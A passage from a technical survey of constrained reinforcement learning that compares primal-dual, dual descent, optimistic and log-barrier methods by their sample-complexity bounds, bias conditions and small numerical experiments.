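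If the policy class is complete, meaning ε_bias = 0, the last policy has a reward gap and violation of order ε after ε^-4 samples. For an incomplete class, Mondal and Aggarwal set τ to the larger of ε and ε_bias^(1/6). The error is then of order ε + ε_bias^(1/6), and the number of samples is of order

ε^-2 · min(ε^-2, ε_bias^(−1/3)).

The published version, Mondal and Aggarwal (2026), states the same sample complexities. For a fixed positive bias, the number of samples grows only as ε^-2. This equals the known lower bound, but the comparison is misleading because ε is no longer the accuracy of the policy. With ε_bias = 10^-6 and constants ignored, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as many samples but lowers the total error only from 0.2 to 0.11.

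### Fisher non-degeneracy

PDR-ANPG's theorem assumes that the policy class is Fisher non-degenerate. The Fisher matrix F(θ) is the average of the score's outer product with itself, and it measures how much a small change in θ changes the policy. Non-degeneracy means that this effect is at least some constant μ > 0 for every θ and in every direction. The regression then has a unique solution, and gradient steps approach it exponentially fast.

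Lu and colleagues point out that log-linear policies lack this property, citing a proof by Ni and Kamgarpour (2025). The two-action problem shows why. If θ is the log-odds of action A, then F(θ) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at p = 1/2, about 0.01 at p = 0.99, and tends to zero as the policy becomes deterministic.

No other parameterization satisfies the assumptions of PDR-ANPG's theorem in that problem. The theorem also assumes bounded scores, and its assumptions must hold for all real θ. With more than one parameter, some direction in parameter space has no effect on the single probability p, so F is singular. With one parameter, non-degeneracy forces the log-odds to change at a minimum rate or faster as θ grows, so p tends to 0 or 1. Bounded scores then make F tend to zero, which contradicts non-degeneracy.

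With more states or actions, the assumptions can hold at the same time, but they exclude policies that are nearly deterministic everywhere. Mondal and Aggarwal's examples of zero bias are tabular softmax policies and linear MDPs, where action values are linear in known features. The natural policy class in both cases is log-linear. Their ε^-4 theorem for complete classes therefore does not cover the simplest complete class.

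Restricting θ to a bounded set and removing redundant parameters could make μ positive again, but it might be tiny. In the theorem's constants, the leftover error grows like μ^-3 and the inner loop's length like μ^-1. The number of samples needed to keep the same accuracy can therefore grow like μ^-4, which means 10,000 times as many samples if μ is ten times smaller.

The assumption is more natural for continuous actions. A Gaussian policy with mean θ and fixed standard deviation σ has Fisher information 1/σ² at every θ. However, its scores are unbounded, and PDR-ANPG's theorem assumes finitely many actions.

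### C-PG and gradient domination

Montenegro and others (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy unregularised and add only a term (ω/2)λ² to the Lagrangian. Minimising over λ ≥ 0 then leaves

V_r(π) − ((v)⁺)²/(2ω),

where v is the constraint violation. Their method, C-PG, therefore aims at the policy that maximises reward minus a quadratic penalty. In the two-action problem this policy has p = 1/2 + ω, with λ = 1.

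Damping λ alone can stop the oscillation. In the two-action problem, if each update of λ uses the new p, gradient steps multiply the squared distance to the saddle point by 1 − ηω per step on average. With η = ω = 0.1, this factor is 0.99, almost the same as with both regularisation terms. Damping only λ also avoids the unbounded logarithms that entropy introduces.

The proof relies on gradient domination instead of entropy. Under this property, at any θ and λ, the gap between the Lagrangian and its maximum over policies is at most a constant times the norm of its gradient in θ. The gradient therefore cannot be small when the gap is large. The weak form of the assumption allows an additional fixed error, which can account for the limits of the policy class.

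The constant can be very large. In the two-action problem with a softmax policy and λ < 1, the shortfall is (1 − λ)(1 − p) and the gradient is (1 − λ)p(1 − p), so their ratio is 1/p. Near "always B", p is close to 0, so the shortfall is near its maximum but the gradient almost vanishes. The constants in C-PG's tabular rate of ε^-2 may be unbounded. For general policies, Lu and colleagues list ε^-6 gradient evaluations under both compatible function approximation and Fisher non-degeneracy, with a bias that depends on the Fisher constant. Mondal and Aggarwal give the method's sample complexity as ε^-7.

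C-PG can explore in actions or in parameters. Exploration in actions uses an ordinary stochastic policy, which draws a new action at every step. Exploration in parameters draws a controller's parameters from a learned distribution at the start of each episode, and the controller can be deterministic. This produces a mixture of controllers, which has the drawbacks of mixtures described earlier. In the two-action problem, suppose the controller takes A when its parameter is positive and B otherwise, and the parameter is normally distributed with mean zero. The distribution as a whole satisfies the constraint exactly, but each controller drawn from it is either "always A" or "always B".

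### Projecting back into the policy class

In their augmented Lagrangian paper, Lu and colleagues first compute the update that an unrestricted policy would make. They then fit π_θ to the updated policy by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, averaged over visited states. For log-linear policies this is a logistic regression with probabilities as labels, and for neural networks the algorithm takes a limited number of gradient steps. The fit requires only value estimates, so the algorithm can reuse one batch of data for several parameter updates.

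For log-linear policies and several constraints, the augmented Lagrangian paper proves a bound of ε^-6 gradient evaluations, assuming coverage and a bias of at most order ε^16. (It prints the bias condition as 1/ε^16, which would hardly restrict the bias, but the same group's dual descent paper gives ε^16.) The method has no τ, so the 16th power must come from something else, and a rough count reproduces it. The last inner solves must be accurate to order ε^4 and take order ε^-4 steps. In each step, a divergence of δ between the target and the fitted policy can change action probabilities by order √δ. If these errors add up, their sum stays below ε^4 only when δ is of order ε^16 or less. For ε = 0.1 that is 10^-16, about the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic.

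The assumption also needs a correction. As written, it bounds the minimum of a cross-entropy loss, which equals the entropy of the target policy even when the fit is perfect. In the two-action problem with p = 1/2, that minimum is log 2, or about 0.69. Lu and colleagues presumably mean the divergence, because they state that the bias is zero for tabular features, which is true of the divergence but not of the cross-entropy.

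### A fixed set of state-action pairs

The dual descent method of Lu and colleagues also extends to log-linear policies. It fits the entropy-regularised action values by a linear function w · φ(s, a) and sets the next policy to

π(a|s) ∝ exp(w · φ(s, a)/τ).

Lu and colleagues fit the regression on a fixed set of representative state-action pairs, called a coreset, because a regression on the pairs that the current policy visits could fit poorly elsewhere. They choose the coreset from the features alone, so the same set works for every policy and every λ. A linear function of d features is determined by its values at a few well-chosen points, and a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz guarantees that a weighted set of at most d(d + 1)/2 pairs is enough to control the error at every pair. If the best linear fit is off by at most ε_bias, the regression on the coreset is off by at most (1 + √d)ε_bias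 at any pair, plus the error from solving the regression. With 60 features, the coreset needs at most 1,830 pairs and the factor 1 + √d is about 8.7.

This removes the assumption about starting states, but the algorithm must be able to evaluate the policy from each pair in the coreset. A known model or a simulator that can start anywhere makes this possible. A robot that always starts at its charging station may be unable to reach some of the pairs.

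With K inner steps per dual update, the method keeps the tabular rate of ε^-(2 + 3/2^K), or ε^-3.5 for K = 1, and handles several constraints. As in the tabular tracking analysis, a bias of e in the action values causes errors of order e/τ in the log-probabilities, e/(τμ) in λ and e/(τ²μ) in the final policy. With τ and μ of order ε, the policy error is of order e/ε³, so the bias must be of order ε⁴ for that error to be of order ε.

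The constants are again large. With γ = 0.9, two actions, one constraint and τ = μ = 0.1, multiplying the factors in the lemmas gives an amplification of about 10^11, so guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would require fitted values accurate to about 10^-12.

### The bias conditions on one scale

The exponents 4, 6, 8 and 16 refer to different quantities, so they are not a direct ranking of the methods. The table omits constants, and its last column gives the square roots of squared errors and divergences to make the entries more comparable.

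| Method | What the bias measures | Tolerated order | Typical error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexact RPG-PD, Ding and colleagues | Mean squared error of action values in the optimal policy's states | ε⁸ | 10^-4 |
| PDR-ANPG, Mondal and Aggarwal | Mean squared error of action advantages under the regularised optimal policy | ε⁶ | 10^-3 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, Lu and colleagues | Divergence between the unrestricted and the fitted policy | ε^16 | 10^-8, in action probabilities |
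| Dual descent, Lu and colleagues | Largest error of action values over all state-action pairs | ε⁴ | 10^-4 |

Lu and colleagues describe their ε⁴ condition as a tighter dependence on the bias than in earlier work. Most of the difference from Ding and colleagues' ε⁸ condition disappears once both are stated in terms of unsquared errors. The dual descent condition is also stricter in one respect, since it covers every state-action pair. A single unusual state that the features represent poorly is enough to violate it, even if no good policy visits that state. In return, the condition does not depend on which states the optimal policy visits.

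A user can rarely verify any of these conditions in advance, because they concern the action values of every policy that the algorithm might produce. It is easier to test the final policy by running it for many episodes, which gives an estimate of its reward and violation regardless of the bias. The reward gap is harder to estimate because the upper bound used in the tabular stopping check requires solving an ordinary Markov decision process exactly, which is infeasible for a large state space.

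## Guarantees for learning in an unknown environment

A learner in an unknown environment can only run a policy for an episode, record what happens and start again. It cannot choose its starting state, and it learns nothing about states it never reaches, so it has to explore. Suppose a corridor has 20 states, and in each state one action moves the agent forward while the other sends it back to the start. In an episode of 20 steps, a policy that picks each action with equal probability reaches the far end about once in a million episodes. Entropy regularisation keeps every action possible, but it does not make the far end easier to reach.

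Estimation errors also enter every step of the convergence proof. Let β_t be the error in evaluating the policy of episode t, and let m be the number of constraints. Tran and colleagues show that the potential Φ_t, which measures the distance to the regularised saddle point, then satisfies

Φ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ητ)Φ_t + Cη² + η(1 + mλ_max)β_t.

The approximation bias of a log-linear policy enters the inequality in the same way. More data reduces β_t but cannot remove this bias.

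### Optimistic value estimates

The standard way to handle missing data is to overestimate the value of actions the learner has rarely tried. For each action in each state at each step, Müller and colleagues average the observed rewards and utilities separately and add a bonus of order 1/√n to each average, where n is the number of visits so far. Another bonus accounts for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. The algorithm evaluates the current policy in this estimated model by dynamic programming and caps values at the largest possible value. The entropy of future actions depends on which states the agent reaches, so the entropy term needs a bonus too.

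The convergence proof shows why overestimates help. It compares the current policy with the regularised optimum π*_τ in the states that π*_τ visits, where the learner may have little data. An estimate that is too low there could keep the learner from ever trying the right action, but one that is too high adds a term whose sign allows the proof to drop it. The remaining error is how much the learner overestimates its current policy, which is roughly the sum of the bonuses along that policy's own trajectories. Those trajectories also supply new data, so the bonuses can replace the coverage assumption used in other proofs.

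The total error over T episodes is at most of order √T. In T episodes of H steps, the learner makes TH visits to at most |S||A|H combinations of state, action and step. The sum of 1/√n over all visits is largest when the visits are spread evenly across these combinations. Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n, the sum over all visits is at most 2H√(|S||A|T). The average error per episode is therefore of order 1/√T, although a single episode can have a large error when the agent enters a new region.

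Optimism can make the learner's policy unsafe because it makes the constraint look easier to satisfy. In the two-action problem, suppose the learner has tried each action 100 times and the bonus is 1/√100 = 0.1. The learner then estimates a utility of 0.1 for action A and 1, the maximum, for action B. By this estimate, p = 0.556 meets the threshold of 1/2, but the policy's true utility is only 0.444.

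### Regularised updates with optimistic estimates

Müller and colleagues use these estimates in the regularised primal-dual updates, which they make once per episode. Their theorem assumes a finite problem and the Slater condition. For T episodes, it sets τ to T^(−1/7), η to order T^(−5/7) and λ_max to order T^(1/14). With high probability, the strong regrets for reward and constraints are then at most of order T^(13/14), or about T^0.93.

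The settings balance several errors. The estimation term in the bound on Φ_T is of order ηλ_max√T = T^(−1/7). Converting this bound on distance into a bound on value takes a square root, which gives T^(−1/14). The two parts of the regularisation bias, τλ_max and 1/λ_max, are also of order T^(−1/14). The error of the final policy is therefore of this order, and an ε-optimal final policy takes on the order of ε^-14 episodes, so halving the error multiplies the number of episodes by 16,384.

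The ε^-10 listed for the same paper among the exact-value methods counts policy-gradient evaluations with a known model, not episodes.

Müller et al. describe their algorithm as needing no prior knowledge of the CMDP, but its settings in the theorem depend on the Slater margin ξ. The algorithms of Kitamura et al., Zuo et al. and Tran et al. also use ξ, to limit λ. In practice, the user has to supply a lower bound on ξ.

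### Decaying regularisation and uniform-PAC

Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm, UOpt-RPGPD, runs without a preset number of episodes. It lowers the regularisation τ_t roughly as t^(−a) and the step size η_t roughly as t^(−c), where t is the episode number, to remove the bias that fixed settings leave.

It also uses a different bonus. The usual one is of order √(log T/n), so in an endless run the bonus of a neglected action keeps growing and can make the learner return to it repeatedly. Kitamura and colleagues adapt a bonus of order √(log log n/n) from earlier work on uniform-PAC. This bonus depends only on how many times the action has been visited, so it stays constant between visits.

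The theorem assumes the Slater condition, a finite problem and, for simplicity, known rewards. With high probability, for every ε at once, the number of episodes with an error above ε is at most of order

ε^(−2/(c − 1/2)) + ε^(−1/a) + a constant.

A larger c reduces the estimation error, and a larger a removes the bias sooner. But each update contracts the distance by a factor of 1 − t^(−(a + c)), and the theorem requires a + c < 1 so that these contractions do not weaken too quickly. Balancing a and c under this limit gives powers of 1/ε above 6, but not 6 itself. Kitamura and colleagues choose a = 1/7 and c = 11/14, which gives a bound of order ε^-7 and a strong regret of order T^(6/7).

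The constant depends on how close a + c is to 1. For this choice, the formula in the theorem gives about 10^45 episodes, regardless of ε. Choosing a = 1/12 and c = 2/3 lowers the constant to about 2 × 10^10 but raises the exponent to 12. The constant is probably an artifact of the proof, since no simulation could show convergence if the algorithm needed that many episodes.

### Decaying safety margins

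Neither algorithm guarantees low total violation during training, because their bounds on strong violation grow almost as fast as T. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) introduces FlexDOME, which adds a safety margin ε_t to the threshold b, so that in episode t it trains against b + ε_t. The margin is large at first, when the estimates are poor, and shrinks as data accumulate. Regularisation, which also decays over time, damps oscillations that could otherwise carry the policy across the margin.

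Earlier algorithms used margins to reduce weak violation, for which the margins only have to outweigh the violations in total. That is not enough for strong violation, because cautious episodes cannot offset unsafe ones. Zuo and colleagues therefore choose a margin that shrinks no faster than the error bound for each episode. Once the margin exceeds that bound, the policy meets the original threshold.

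The learner loses reward because it is more cautious than necessary. Zuo and colleagues prove that strong reward regret is at most of order T^(5/6), which matches the sum of the margins t^(−1/6) over T episodes, about 1.2T^(5/6). They also prove that strong violation is at most a constant times powers of log T, and they give a last-iterate guarantee. They again assume a finite problem and the Slater condition, but the thresholds may be unknown too, as long as the learner sees noisy samples of them.

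A near-constant total still allows some unsafe episodes, mostly early ones if the margins work as intended. As with a fixed tightened threshold, the early margins must stay below ξ, so if a constraint is only just feasible, the learner has little protection early on, when its estimates are worst.

### Learning without a model of the environment

The three algorithms above store a visit count for every state and action, which is impossible in large problems. Tran and colleagues remove both the counts and the transition model. Their critic estimates action values directly from recorded trajectories, and their actor is a log-linear policy fitted to the ideal multiplicative update. The convergence proof depends only on bounds for the errors of these two parts, so it applies to different kinds of critic.

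The main example is a linear CMDP, in which rewards, utilities and transition probabilities are all linear in known features φ(s, a). The critic fits future values by regularised least squares and adds the bonus

α√(φ(s, a)ᵀ Σ^(−1) φ(s, a)), with Σ = I + the sum of φφᵀ over the data.

If every state-action pair has its own feature, the bonus is α/√(1 + n), which is essentially the tabular bonus. In general, the bonus can be small even for a state the agent has never seen, if that state's features are a combination of familiar ones.

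The actor needs only the differences between the values of actions in the same state, because a term common to all actions cancels in the softmax. Tran and colleagues fit these differences on a fixed set of states and pairs of actions, similar to the coreset of the dual descent method. The final policy's reward gap and violation are then at most of order

ε + H^(5/3) ξ^(−1/3) ε_act^(1/3),

where ε_act is the error of the actor's fit. To keep the second term at order ε, ε_act must be of order ξε³/H⁵. With H = 5, ξ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 3 × 10^-7.

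Even with linear transitions and rewards, the actor error may not be this small, because the bonuses and cut-offs are nonlinear and can take the critic's values outside the span of the features. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the actor may need richer features. In tabular problems, ε_act is zero.

A second theorem covers general function classes. It requires that applying one step of dynamic programming to any bounded value function produces a function in the class. The number of features is replaced by the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs where the value at each input can't be predicted from the values at earlier ones. The exponents of ε stay the same, and neither theorem depends on the number of states.

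### Fresh data and reused data

Tran and colleagues analyse two ways to supply the critic with data. The on-policy version runs each new policy for N episodes and then discards those episodes. The off-policy version runs each policy for one episode and keeps them all. It can reuse old episodes because a recorded transition describes the environment regardless of which policy produced it.

The contraction inequality shows how many episodes the off-policy version saves by reusing old ones. An evaluation error of β in every update adds a term of order β/τ to Φ_t, as an approximation bias does. With τ of order ε, keeping Φ_t at order ε² requires β of order ε³. Sampling errors shrink like 1/√N, so one evaluation takes ε^-6 episodes. The on-policy version collects that many for each of ε^-4 updates, or ε^-10 in total. The off-policy version makes smaller updates and needs ε^-6 of them, with one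 new episode each. By the end, it evaluates its policies on about ε^-6 stored episodes, as many as the on-policy version collects for a single update.

Reusing data has two drawbacks. Because the stored data influenced the current policy, the error bounds must hold for every policy the actor could have reached, which adds a term that depends on the number of actor features. The off-policy version also makes more updates, each on a growing data set.

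### Episode counts compared

The table follows the comparison by Tran and colleagues for tabular problems, with all constants and logarithms omitted.

| Method | Episodes for an ε-optimal final policy | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | ε^-14 | 10^14 |
| Tran and colleagues, on-policy | ε^-10 | 10^10 |
| Kitamura and colleagues | ε^-7 | 10^7 |
| Zuo and colleagues | ε^-6 | 10^6 |
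| Tran and colleagues, off-policy | ε^-6 | 10^6 |
| General lower bound | ε^-2 | 100 |

A uniform-PAC bound limits the number of bad episodes but does not by itself show when the last one occurs. However, the proof by Kitamura and colleagues bounds the distance to the regularised optimum by a function that decreases with the episode number. This supports reading their ε^-7 bound as a limit on when the last bad episode occurs.

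Most of the improvement in the exponent from 14 to 6 comes from the conversion. With the older conversion, Tran and colleagues' analysis gives an off-policy count of ε^-12. They also point out that a suitable model-based critic could use the same argument, so the gain is not specific to model-free learning.

The omitted constants are enormous. For a tabular problem, the off-policy bound of Tran and colleagues is of order

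(|S||A|)³ m⁴ H^16/(ξ⁶ε⁶).

With five states, five actions, five steps, one constraint and ξ = 1, this comes to about 2 × 10^21 episodes at ε = 0.1. The bounds are therefore useful for comparing analyses but not for planning a training run.

The lower bound, which Tran and colleagues take from Domingues and colleagues (2021), applies to episodic reinforcement learning in general. The stricter limit for players with bandit feedback does not carry over to CMDPs, so ε^-2 is the relevant target, and linear programming already reaches it. Kitamura and colleagues list a bound of order |S|²|A|H²ε^-2 episodes for Online-CRL, a linear programming algorithm by HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), to find a policy that is ε-optimal with high probability. Finding one good final policy in a small tabular problem therefore need not take ε^-6 episodes. That higher count comes from the current proofs for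 primal-dual methods, and the argument for using these methods is that they extend to problems too large for linear programming.

Policy-gradient methods also reach ε^-2 when there is no constraint. Ju and Lan (2025), in *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning*, prove a high-probability bound of that order for the last iterate of policy mirror descent, a family that includes the multiplicative update. Their learner has a single stream of experience and can never restart. They assume that some optimal policy explores enough, which the results with bonuses do not need. Still, their result suggests that sampling noise alone does not explain the exponent of 6.

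### Strong regret and the final policy

Strong regret can be much lower than in the theorems above. According to Zuo and colleagues, *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi and colleagues, 2025) achieves strong regret and strong violation of order √T without knowing a safe policy. No algorithm can improve on this order for reward regret. Zuo and colleagues classify the result as average-iterate convergence only. Over a million episodes, a √T bound allows about a thousand very bad episodes, and the last episode may be one of them.

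The bound does help a user who is willing to pick the policy at random. Suppose T is large enough that the average positive reward gap and the average positive violation are both at most ε. Since neither error can be negative, Markov's inequality implies that a randomly chosen episode has a reward gap above 4ε with probability at most 1/4, and the same holds for the violation. Both errors are therefore at most 4ε with probability at least 1/2. The user can choose ten episode numbers at random before training, store only those ten policies and test them after training. The user then selects the policy with the highest reward among those with a violation of at most 4ε. This procedure fails less than once in a thousand runs.

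With √T strong regret, training and testing together take on the order of ε^-2 episodes, far fewer than any last-iterate bound in the table. The powers-of-two example, in which the final policy is bad but nearly all others are good, is therefore a problem only for someone who deploys the final policy. A last-iterate guarantee is nevertheless more convenient because it requires no test phase and applies to a learner that stays in use while it trains.

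### Keeping every policy feasible

A learner can violate safety constraints during training even if its final policy is good. Müller and colleagues show that at most about T^(13/14)/ε of T episodes violate a constraint by ε or more. Ignoring constants, this limit is 3.7 million for a million episodes and ε = 0.1, so it guarantees nothing in this case. FlexDOME has a far better bound but still allows some violations. To avoid them entirely, a learner needs some information about safety before it starts.

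Log-barrier methods begin with a policy that is known to be safe. They maximise

V_r(π) + c Σ_i log(V_{u_i}(π) − b_i)

for a small weight c. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as a policy approaches the boundary of any constraint, so gradient steps turn back before they reach it. In the two-action problem, the objective is p + c log(1/2 − p), and its maximum is at p = 1/2 − c. The policy gives up c in reward and keeps a safety margin of c. Regularised primal-dual methods err in the opposite direction, since their limit violates the constraint by τλ*.

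The barrier also replaces the min-max game between the policy and λ with gradient ascent on a single fixed objective, so the iterates have no min-max saddle point to circle. The gradient of this objective is the gradient of V_r plus the sum of the gradients of the V_{u_i}, each multiplied by c/(V_{u_i} − b_i). This multiplier acts as λ, but it is computed from the current policy and is not updated separately.

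The steps must be small enough not to cross the barrier. With c = 0.05 and p = 0.1, the slope in the two-action problem is 0.875, and a step size of 0.5 would take p to 0.54, past the boundary. The learner therefore needs a bound on how quickly the constraint values change with the policy parameters, so that it can verify that a nearby policy is safe without running it.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) prove global convergence for a log-barrier method in CMDPs with observed rewards and utilities. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that this method's safety guarantee covers the policies between updates but not any extra policies run to estimate gradients. Their method, ZO-LBPG, keeps these extra policies feasible too. It is intended for language models that should be as helpful as possible within limits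 on harmful output, and the learner receives only yes-or-no judgements from people.

ZO-LBPG estimates a gradient by perturbing the policy slightly in many random directions and asking evaluators to compare the results with those of the current policy. Both policies in a comparison use the same random seed, which greatly reduces the noise because their outputs are identical until they first choose different actions. The algorithm also estimates each safety margin from direct judgements of harmfulness. Errors in these estimates matter most near the boundary, because the algorithm divides by the margin, which is small there. If the true margin is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.02, the push away from the boundary is half as strong as it should be. The algorithm therefore uses a cautious lower estimate.

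Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ZO-LBPG runs only feasible policies and converges to an approximately optimal one. The proof assumes a known starting policy that satisfies every constraint with a positive margin. For a language model, this could be an earlier, cautious version. The proof also assumes a version of the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition from optimisation, which requires that, near the boundary, some change of the parameters improves all the nearly violated constraints at once. Otherwise, the corrections for different constraints could cancel out.

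For a policy with d parameters, the method needs on the order of ε^-6 + d³ε^-5 trajectories and ε^-8 + d⁵ε^-7 human judgements. Chen and colleagues stress that the leading terms, ε^-6 and ε^-8, do not depend on d, and that the first matches the trajectory count of Ni and Kamgarpour. But ε^-6 exceeds d³ε^-5 only when ε is below 1/d³. With 100 parameters and ε = 0.1, ε^-6 is 10^6 trajectories while d³ε^-5 is 10^11, and d⁵ε^-7 is 10^17 human judgements.

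## What numerical experiments show

The bounds in the preceding sections range from thousands of steps to more than 10^20, but the experiments below run for 1,000 to 15,000 policy updates on small problems. The experiments confirm that plain primal-dual methods oscillate and that regularisation and optimistic steps damp the oscillation.

### One random problem with exact values

Ding and colleagues generated a tabular CMDP with random transitions, rewards between 0 and 1, and utilities between −1 and 1. The discount factor is 0.9, the starting distribution is uniform, and the utility value must be at least 0. They solved a linear programme over occupancy measures to find the optimal reward value, 8.16, so they could compare every policy with the exact solution.

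One experiment compared four primal-dual methods with the same step size, η = 0.1. NPG-PD, which has no regularisation, kept oscillating, and its last policy violated the constraint. RPG-PD, with τ = 0.08, oscillated at first and then settled at a reward slightly below the optimum. OPG-PD hardly oscillated and reached a reward of 8.16. PID Lagrangian hardly oscillated either, but its reward stayed far below the optimum.

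Ding and colleagues report that the final policies of RPG-PD and OPG-PD both meet the constraint. RPG-PD's policy probably meets it only to within the accuracy of the plot, because the method's limit violates the constraint by τλ whenever λ is positive. When they trained against a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0, both methods settled at utility values above 0.

RPG-PD's behaviour depended on the balance between τ and η. With η = 0.1, the oscillation died out for τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05 but continued for τ = 0.01. With τ = 0.01, lowering η to 0.01 made the oscillation less frequent and gave the best reward of the three settings, but slowed convergence. The regularised gradient method behaves the same way in the two-action problem.

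Three dual methods (PMD-PD, AR-CPO and accelerated dual descent) also oscillated. Each made 53 updates of λ with 20 policy steps per update, for the same total of 1,060 policy steps as RPG-PD and OPG-PD. Ding and colleagues suggest that the inner loops were too inaccurate to give a good direction for λ. The settings support this explanation, since the standard bound for entropy-regularised policy steps only guarantees that 20 steps of size 1 with τ = 0.08 reduce the inner error to about a fifth of its initial value. The plots also include the policies inside the inner loops, which these methods would not normally return. The comparison therefore shows that dual methods can do badly with a rough inner solver, but it does not show whether they oscillate with an accurate one.

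CRPO, which uses no dual variable, switches between improving the reward and reducing constraint violation. Its final reward was slightly lower than OPG-PD's, and it oscillated mildly and was more conservative than necessary.

Ding and colleagues also tested OPG-PD with step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The distance to the optimal policy fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and it fell faster with larger steps. Two optimistic methods with multiplicative updates, one of them the policy version of ReLOAD, converged more slowly at the same step sizes. But the same step size can move the policy by different amounts in different methods. In the two-action problem, OPG-PD changes p by half of η times the difference in action values, while a multiplicative step changes it by at most a quarter of that product. Part of the difference in speed may therefore come from the choice of step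 size.

In *ReLOAD* (2023), Moskovitz and colleagues optimised a fixed reward, mixed with the optimal weights, and found that this did not match the performance of the ReLOAD algorithm. The result agrees with the earlier argument that knowing λ* is not enough to find the optimal policy.

Ding and colleagues run all their tests on a single random problem. Each run is deterministic because it uses exact values and a fixed starting point, so repeating it would give the same result. Running the methods on many random problems would show how often the same ranking holds.

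### PID Lagrangian

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) introduced PID Lagrangian. Ding and colleagues cite their paper when discussing the oscillation and overshoot that averages hide. PID Lagrangian sets λ with a PID controller, a standard engineering tool that combines the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. An ordinary dual update uses only the accumulated violation.

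The term for the current violation is enough to damp the two-action problem. Let K be its weight, let x = p − 1/2, and let y be the deviation of the accumulated part of λ from 1. Gradient steps then give

x_{t+1} = (1 − ηK)x_t − ηy_t and y_{t+1} = y_t + ηx_t.

With η = 0.1 and K = 0.2, the squared distance to the solution shrinks by about 1% per step on average, roughly as fast as with regularisation at τ = 0.1. Unlike regularisation, the extra term does not bias the solution, because the accumulated part stops changing only when the violation is zero.

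PID Lagrangian's poor reward in the experiment is therefore probably due to unsuitable weights or slow progress, not to a flaw in the point it converges to. The experiment used one shared step size for all methods, so it does not show how PID Lagrangian would perform after tuning.

### A bandit and two grid worlds

In their dual descent paper, Lu and colleagues test their method on the two-action problem with the threshold raised from 0.5 to 0.7. The best policy then picks action A with probability 0.3, and λ* is still 1.

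NPG-PD's policy oscillated in a 1,000-step run that used the policy step size of 2 log 2 (about 1.39) and dual step size of 2/√1000 (about 0.063) from its average-iterate theorem. A direct calculation also predicts the oscillation, so it is not a result of poor tuning. Near the solution, the policy takes about 47 steps to complete each cycle, and its distance from the solution grows by a factor of about 1.5 per cycle.

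For their own method, Lu and colleagues used one inner step per dual update, set β, τ and μ to 0.01, and made 950 dual updates. They then ran 50 policy steps at the final λ. They describe the reward gap and violation as converging to zero, but with these settings the limit is p = 0.310, which violates the constraint by 0.010. This bias is easy to miss on the same axes as the much larger swings of NPG-PD.

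A second comparison uses two grid worlds. In Constrained Cliff World, with 21 states and four actions, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a chasm. In Constrained Deep Sea Treasure, with 25 states and two actions, it has to reach a treasure while avoiding two landmines. Lu and colleagues gave each of six methods about 1,000 policy steps and chose the settings by grid search:

| Method | Settings tried |
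|---|---|
| RPG-PD | 75 |
| Regularised primal-dual, Müller and colleagues | 75 |
| ReLOAD | 25 |
| Accelerated dual descent, Ying and colleagues | 16 |
| Dual descent with one inner step | 4 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 3 |

In the reported experiments, the proposed dual descent method converged steadily, without oscillation. This was not due to a larger search, although the method's fixed regularisation weights, τ = μ = 0.0001, were also chosen.

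The settings chosen for each method were those with the smallest reward gap among those whose final policy violated the constraint by at most 0.001. Because this rule checks only the final policy, an oscillating run can pass if it happens to stop when its violation is within the limit, and a larger grid of settings makes this more likely. Requiring the last 100 policies to meet the same limit would exclude most such cases.

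The treasure problem is hard by the theorems' standards. Its threshold is 9.99 and no policy has a utility value above 10, so the Slater margin is at most 0.01, which makes the general bound on λ* at least 1,000. The short run still converged, so the worst-case constants are far too pessimistic for this problem.

The λ² term cannot explain the convergence. With μ = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, the largest step size in the grid, the theorem's contraction factor exp(−βμT/2) is about 0.995 after T = 950 updates, so the term removes only about half a percent of the initial error. The convergence probably comes mostly from the curvature that entropy gives the dual function.

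These tests do not cover the method's main theoretical advantage either. Lu and colleagues prove their bounds without the coverage assumption, but in both grid worlds the agent is equally likely to start in any state, so the assumption holds. A fixed starting state would have been more informative.

### Learning from samples

Tran and colleagues test a learner that does not know its environment, a linear CMDP with four steps per episode, ten states, six actions and six features. The utility value must be at least 2.14. This constraint is binding, and the best feasible policy has a reward value of about 2.2. The learner sees random rewards and utilities. The experimenters use the hidden model only to compute the exact values of the learner's policies.

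Tran and colleagues compare τ = 0.02 with τ = 0 over 15,000 updates. The on-policy version collects 32,000 new episodes for every update, or 480 million per run, while the off-policy version uses 15,000 episodes in total. The step size is 0.02 on-policy and 0.05 off-policy. They explain that they use large batches to isolate the last iterate's behaviour, not to compare how much data the two versions need.

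Their plots show one run of each version, in which regularisation damps the early oscillation and flattens the curves. To summarise all 30 runs, they record the signed constraint gap every ten updates from update 13,010 to update 15,000. For each run, they drop the highest and lowest 10% of these values and measure the range of the rest. The table gives the median of these ranges, with the middle half of the runs in brackets.

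| Version | Regularised | Unregularised |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 0.0027 (0.0023 to 0.0037) | 0.2234 (0.2199 to 0.2247) |
| Off-policy | 0.0068 (0.0052 to 0.0084) | 0.1790 (0.0794 to 0.3122) |

Regularisation reduces the median fluctuation by a factor of about 80 on-policy and 26 off-policy. The unregularised off-policy runs differ widely, so a single plotted run may not be typical. On-policy, the large batches remove most of the sampling noise, and the 30 runs behave almost identically.

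The statistic measures how much the constraint gap moves, so a run that settles on an unsafe policy with a constant violation of 0.1 would score zero. The regularised limit is biased, and for this problem the general bound allows a violation as large as 0.083, about 30 times the on-policy fluctuation. Reporting the median gap next to its range would show how large the bias is.

### Why the runs do not test the exponents

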